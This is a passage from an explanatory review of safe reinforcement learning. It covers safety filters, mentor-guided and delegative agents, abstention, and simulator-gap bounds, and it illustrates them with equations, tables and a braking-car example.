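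The budget limits the expected cost of an episode, so the theorem allows occasional accidents. In the simulations, the researchers usually estimated costs by averaging 128 runs, and that average can stay within the budget even if a few runs go badly. They leave learning without resets and limits on individual states to future work. SOOPER's information about danger comes from the simulator or recorded data used to build the backup policy, and from the designers' estimate of how wrong that source could be.

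### A filter that costs nothing in the long run

A safety filter checks each action the agent proposes and replaces any that could lead to an unsafe or doomed state. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that the right filter does not reduce the performance the agent eventually reaches, although many engineers suspect that filtering interferes with learning.

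Let $A_{\text{safe}}(s)$ be the set of actions in state $s$ that have no chance of leading to an unsafe or doomed state. A perfect filter $\phi$ turns every proposed action into one from this set and leaves an action unchanged if it is already in the set. The agent then learns in a filtered decision process with the transition probabilities and rewards

$$T_\phi(s' \mid s,a) = T(s' \mid s, \phi(s,a)), \qquad r_\phi(s,a) = r(s,\phi(s,a))$$

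The agent may propose any action, but the filter lets only safe actions reach the real environment. If training starts in a safe state from which violations can be avoided, no learning algorithm can cause a violation. The filtered process is also an ordinary Markov decision process, so an algorithm that converges on such processes converges here too, if its usual conditions hold.

The proof that nothing is lost compares two equations for the best possible value. In the filtered process, the agent maximizes over all actions, but the filter changes them first. An agent that must be safe maximizes only over safe actions. Since the filter can produce every safe action and no others, the two maxima are equal:

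$$\max_{a \in A}\big\{ r(s,\phi(s,a)) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')] \big\} = \max_{a \in A_{\text{safe}}(s)}\big\{ r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')] \big\}$$

On the left, $s'$ is the state that follows the filtered action. With a discount factor below 1, this equation has only one solution, so the best values are the same in both processes. If the agent finds a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best in the filtered process, combining it with the filter gives a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best safe policy.

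A perfect safety filter removes the conflict between endless exploration and safety. Without a filter, an ε-greedy car that started 10.5 m from the wall at 10 m/s crashed in about 44% of approaches. With a perfect filter, the car can propose to coast as often as the convergence theorem requires, and the filter brakes instead whenever coasting would be fatal. But the car must keep the filter after training. At the critical steps, it brakes whichever action it proposes, so both entries in the table converge to the same value. The car therefore learns no preference for braking, and without the filter it may well coast.

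"No cost" also has a narrow meaning, because the comparison is with the best policy that has no chance of a violation. If the tyres slip in one second out of a thousand, the filter has to brake 20 m from the wall instead of 10 m. This is not a loss under the theorem, because the best safe policy brakes there too. The theorem also doesn't cover how quickly the agent learns.

Oh and colleagues tested two approximate filters on a simulated car with two tasks, driving to a goal among pillars and following a circle inside walls. They first trained a fallback policy and a network that estimates how safe each state is. One filter relied on the network's estimate. The other simulated the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy, and allowed the action only if the car nearly stopped without a violation.

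The simulating filter allowed no violations in five runs of each task. The network-based filter allowed some, but fewer than CPO or an ordinary learner that merely ended the episode after each violation. Agents with either filter earned at least as much reward as those without. On the circle task, the agent with the simulating filter learned faster and ended with a higher reward than the others, perhaps because it didn't waste time running into the wall.

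### Where does the filter come from?

The count of zero violations covers only the 100,000 or 150,000 steps of training on the task. The fallback policy had already trained for two million steps in the simulator, in episodes that ended whenever the car broke the limit. The simulating filter could also try out each action in advance, which requires an accurate model of the car. For the network-based filter, the researchers compared several thresholds and kept the one with the highest reward and the fewest violations. On a real car, the violations during such a comparison could cause damage or injury.

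Exact methods can compute the safe set if the dynamics are known, but according to Oh and colleagues they do not scale beyond six continuous state variables. The observations in their tasks had 40 and 72 dimensions. If the dynamics are unknown, no one can build a perfect filter in advance, because the designer would have to know exactly which states are doomed. In the Heaven or Hell problem, the designer would already have to know which action leads to Hell.

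A filter can be safe without an exact model of the car's brakes. If the designers can guarantee only 4 m/s² of deceleration, the filter has to start braking a car moving at 10 m/s when it is 12.5 m from the wall. If the brakes can actually deliver 5 m/s², the car soon has distance to spare, and the filter lets the agent ease off again. The agent can still stop right at the wall, but this takes 2.5 seconds from the 12.5 m point, compared with 2.25 for a car that coasts to 10 m and then brakes fully. The designers' caution therefore adds a quarter of a second to each stop. The agent could recover this time by measuring its brakes during safe stops, if the designers let the filter use the result.

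### Asking a mentor

Plaut and colleagues give the agent no model of its environment and no list of dangers, but it can ask a mentor which action to take. There may be infinitely many states, some mistakes may be permanent, and nobody resets the agent. The agent never sees a reward, so it can learn only what the mentor would do.

The agent also starts with a set of candidate policies that includes the mentor's. At each step of a run of $N$ steps, it does the following:

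1. The candidates vote on the action, with more weight for those that have agreed with the mentor so far. The agent draws a proposed action in proportion to the votes.
2. It looks through the unfamiliar states in which it has asked for help and the mentor chose this same action. If none of them is within a distance $\varepsilon$, it asks again and does what the mentor does.
3. Otherwise, the state counts as familiar, and the agent takes the proposed action.
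4. With a small probability $k/N$, it also asks the mentor in order to check the candidates. Each one that disagrees with the mentor keeps only 37% of its weight before the program rescales the weights.

In step 2, the agent can act without asking the mentor only if the mentor has chosen the same action in a nearby state. If the agent proposes to coast but the mentor has only braked near that state, the agent must ask for help.

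The main assumption, "local generalization", is that an action the mentor takes in one state works almost as well in a similar state. If the two states are a distance $x$ apart, copying the action changes the transition probabilities by at most $Lx$, for some constant $L$. The agent does not need to know $L$, but it must measure distances between states correctly.

This condition can be demanding. Suppose the mentor coasts at 12.01 m from the wall and brakes at 12.00 m, and the two actions never lead to the same next state. The probabilities then differ completely over 1 cm, so $L$ must be at least 100 per metre. If the mentor switches abruptly on a continuous road, no finite $L$ is enough. Plaut and colleagues suggest describing states so that situations calling for different actions are far apart, but they admit that such a description may be hard to find.

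For example, with two state variables and a million steps, the theorem sets $\varepsilon = N^{-1/3} = 0.01$ and $k = N^{5/6} = 100{,}000$, so the agent checks its candidates on about one step in ten. Leaving out constants, logarithms and a factor for the number of candidates, it disagrees with the mentor in familiar states about ten times. Each time, the mentor has taken the agent's chosen action in a state less than 0.01 away, so the disagreement raises the chance of a catastrophe by at most $0.01L$. The total increase over the run is therefore at most about $0.1L$, and it tends to zero as the run gets longer.

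With $n$ state variables, both the regret and the number of questions are at most of order

$$N^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}$$

The regret bound also contains $L$, and the bound on questions contains the diameter of the visited region to the power $n$. Regret is measured against a mentor that starts from the same state and then acts independently. An agent that ends up in Hell while its mentor reaches Heaven therefore has nearly the maximum regret, and the theorem limits how likely that is. Regret and the number of questions both grow more slowly than $N$, so the agent's average performance approaches the mentor's, and it asks for help on a shrinking share of steps.

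That share falls very slowly when there are many variables. With constants set to one, it is $N^{-1/(2n+2)}$:

| State variables | Share of steps with a question in a run of a million steps | Steps until the share falls to 10% | Time at ten steps per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10,000 | 17 minutes |
| 2 | 10% | 1 million | 28 hours |
| 10 | 53% | $10^{22}$ | 32 trillion years |

The exponent comes from the number of questions the agent must ask to cover the state space. Plaut and colleagues describe their bounds as barely sublinear for large $n$ and say the algorithm is not ready for practical use. They expect recorded data to help, because the agent would not have to cover the whole space with questions.

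The agent learns about danger only from the mentor, so it can be no safer than the mentor. If the mentor drives into walls, an agent that does the same has zero regret. The theory also assumes that the mentor answers instantly. A car moving at 10 m/s half a metre from an obstacle would reach it in 0.05 seconds, so a human mentor would have to step in much earlier.

### Learning more than the mentor shows

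An agent that also observes rewards can do better than its mentor. In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Vanessa Kosoy describes an agent that occasionally delegates an action to an advisor. The agent samples a plausible model of the environment, as in Thompson sampling, and a separate routine decides which actions to delegate. The regret bound holds in environments with traps and does not require episodes, but it covers only finite Markov decision processes with finitely many hypotheses about the environment.

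A non-expert can be the advisor if it avoids catastrophic actions and has some chance of taking a nearly optimal one, according to *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, a post on the same approach. An action is catastrophic if it causes a loss that stays significant however patient the agent is. The agent takes an action in a state only after seeing the advisor take it there. Suppose the best route starts with a right turn, which the advisor takes on only 1% of visits. The agent needs about 100 delegations on average to see a right turn, and from then on it can turn right every time. This method does not work if states never repeat, and even in finite tasks the regret bound grows in proportion to the number of states.

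Mentee, the agent that Cohen, Catt and Hutter propose in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, can learn in any environment that a program can simulate. It never explores by itself. Most of the time, it takes the action with the highest expected value given its current beliefs, and it defers to the mentor with probability

$$\sum_{m=1}^{\infty}\sum_{k=0}^{m-1} \frac{1}{m^2(m+1)}\,\min\Big\{1,\ \frac{\eta}{m}\,V_{m,k}\Big\}$$

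Here $V_{m,k}$ is the information the agent expected, $k$ steps ago, to gain from $m$ steps of mentorship, and $\eta$ is a constant. This includes information about both the environment and the mentor's habits. In the first few steps, $k$ cannot exceed the number of steps so far. The weights $1/(m^2(m+1))$ add up to 1, so the result is always a probability.

The probability that Mentee defers to the mentor tends to zero. If it kept exceeding some fixed positive value, Mentee would gain an infinite amount of information, but its initial uncertainty is finite. Once Mentee has almost nothing left to learn from the mentor, it can predict accurately how well the mentor's policy would do. If its own policy did worse, Mentee would change it. In the limit, Mentee therefore performs at least as well as the mentor would from the same position.

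This guarantee is limited because it compares Mentee with a mentor "from the same position". If Mentee falls into a trap, the comparison is with a mentor in the same trap. Cohen, Catt and Hutter warn that their results do not guarantee safety overall. Mentee can still destroy itself when it is not exploring, if it wrongly rates a dangerous action as the best.

In a grid world with traps, the mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. The Mentee agent earned more reward than this mentor and more than the three asymptotically optimal agents. It deferred to the mentor on about 7% of steps.

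| | Kind of environment | What the mentor must do | Performance compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaut and colleagues | infinitely many states, with traps | act similarly well in similar states | the mentor, from the same starting state |
| *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* | finitely many states, with traps | avoid catastrophes and sometimes act nearly optimally | the best policy |
| Mentee | any computable environment | follow a policy that the agent considers possible | the mentor, from the agent's current position |

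Cohen, Catt and Hutter agree that letting the mentor veto dangerous actions would be a better approach if the mentor could recognize them all. But a person may avoid a complicated dangerous sequence of actions only because it would never occur to them, and might not recognize the danger if an agent proposed it.

### When nobody is there to ask

A mentor may be too expensive to provide for every machine, or too slow to answer. Liaw and Plaut instead let the agent choose between following a policy it learned beforehand and abstaining for a reward of 0. As in their impossibility result, the policy is known to work for one familiar input but may be disastrous for inputs far from it.

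Another of their theorems shows why the agent must look at the input before it acts. Suppose the reward for acting is $1 - L\|x\|$, where $\|x\|$ is the distance from the familiar input and $L$ again limits how fast the reward can change with distance. If very distant inputs are common enough to make the average distance infinite, an agent that acts in the first round whatever the input has infinite expected regret from that round alone.

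Their algorithm acts only within a distance of $\ln N$ from the familiar input, where $N$ is the number of rounds, and abstains everywhere else. It divides this trusted region into small cubes and acts in each cube until the results show, with high confidence, that acting there is harmful. From then on, it abstains in that cube.

With $L = 1$ and a million rounds, the trusted region has a radius of about 14. The reward is positive at the familiar input, so even the worst action inside the region loses only about 14. The agent therefore does learn from harmful trials, but the designers' assumptions limit the harm each one can do. For inputs with $n$ dimensions, its regret is at most of order

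$$N^{\frac{n+1}{n+2}}(\ln N)^{n+1} + N\,p$$

where $p$ is the probability that an input falls outside the trusted region. For any fixed distribution of inputs, this grows more slowly than $N$, but the growth can be close to linear. With $n = 2$ and constants set to one, the first term falls below $N$ only after about $10^{20}$ rounds.

The designers supply the knowledge of danger through $L$, the noise level, the familiar input and the assumption that abstaining is always harmless. That assumption may suit a program that reads X-rays and can leave a scan to a doctor who would have read it anyway, but not a car on a motorway, where doing nothing is dangerous. Liaw and Plaut also point out that an error in their model is irreparable only relative to a fixed number of rounds, because a long enough run can make up for any finite loss. Representing a trap from which the agent could never recover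 would require a different model.

### Simulators and recorded data

A simulator moves the crashes out of the real world, as it did for the fallback policy of Oh and colleagues. It leaves behind the difference between the simulated and the real machine. Roknilamouki, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Offline Pessimism*, define this gap in state $s$ as

$$\Delta(s) = \sup_a\Big[\, d\big(\hat T(\cdot \mid s,a),\, T(\cdot \mid s,a)\big) + \lambda\,\big|\hat r(s,a) - r(s,a)\big| \,\Big]$$

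where $\hat T$ and $\hat r$ are the simulator's transition probabilities and rewards, $d$ is a distance between probability distributions, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of errors in the reward. The supremum picks the action for which the simulator is most wrong.

If designers can bound the gap between simulator and reality, they can train a policy that is safe for every possibility within that bound. Suppose the simulated car brakes at 5.5 m/s², and the designers say that the real value is at most 1 m/s² lower. At 10 m/s, a policy that allows for 4.5 m/s² starts to brake 11.1 m from the wall. The real car brakes at 5 m/s², so it stops with 1.1 m to spare. But if the designers wrongly say that the gap is at most 0.3 m/s², the policy starts to brake only 9.6 m from the wall, and the car hits it at about 2 m/s. Wendl and colleagues rely on the same kind of bound when SOOPER's backup policy comes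 from a simulator.

Learning from recorded data doesn't require a simulator, but the data show only what earlier drivers did. Suppose a cautious driver going 10 m/s always started braking 15 m from the wall and slowed at a steady 3.3 m/s². The records show that this is safe, but not how strong the brakes are. An agent that learns from them has to brake at 15 m too, or guess how much later it could brake. Records that show exactly where crashes begin probably include a crash.

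Offline methods usually deal with this by penalizing or forbidding unfamiliar actions. Roknilamouki and colleagues point out that this keeps the first policy safe but prevents it from collecting the data that would improve it. They therefore train a policy that explores along the edge of the familiar region. Its settings stay fixed while it is in use, so the designers can test it beforehand. The data it collects go into the next round of offline training.

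The method assumes that the agent has a function $U(s)$ that is never smaller than the true gap, and it uses a target level of uncertainty that is considered safe. Rewarding the agent for being at that level doesn't work, because the agent moves to one spot on the edge and stays there. Rewarding it for moving towards higher uncertainty fails for a similar reason. If the agent earns 0.3 for going from an uncertainty of 0.2 to 0.5, it earns nothing more for circling at 0.5. The method therefore adds a reward for moving along the edge, and reverses the reward for moving towards higher uncertainty beyond the target so that the agent turns back. In a simulated navigation task, the agent followed the edge of the uncertain area and then went on to its goal.

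$U$ is hard to find because the true gap depends on the real transition probabilities, so nobody can compute it in advance. Roknilamouki and colleagues suggest estimating the gap from how unfamiliar a state is, checking the estimate against prediction errors on data kept out of training, and adding a safety margin. But those data also come from states already visited, so they are a weak guide to unvisited ones. In their test, the researchers wrote $U$ by hand, so the agent started with information about where its simulator was unreliable.
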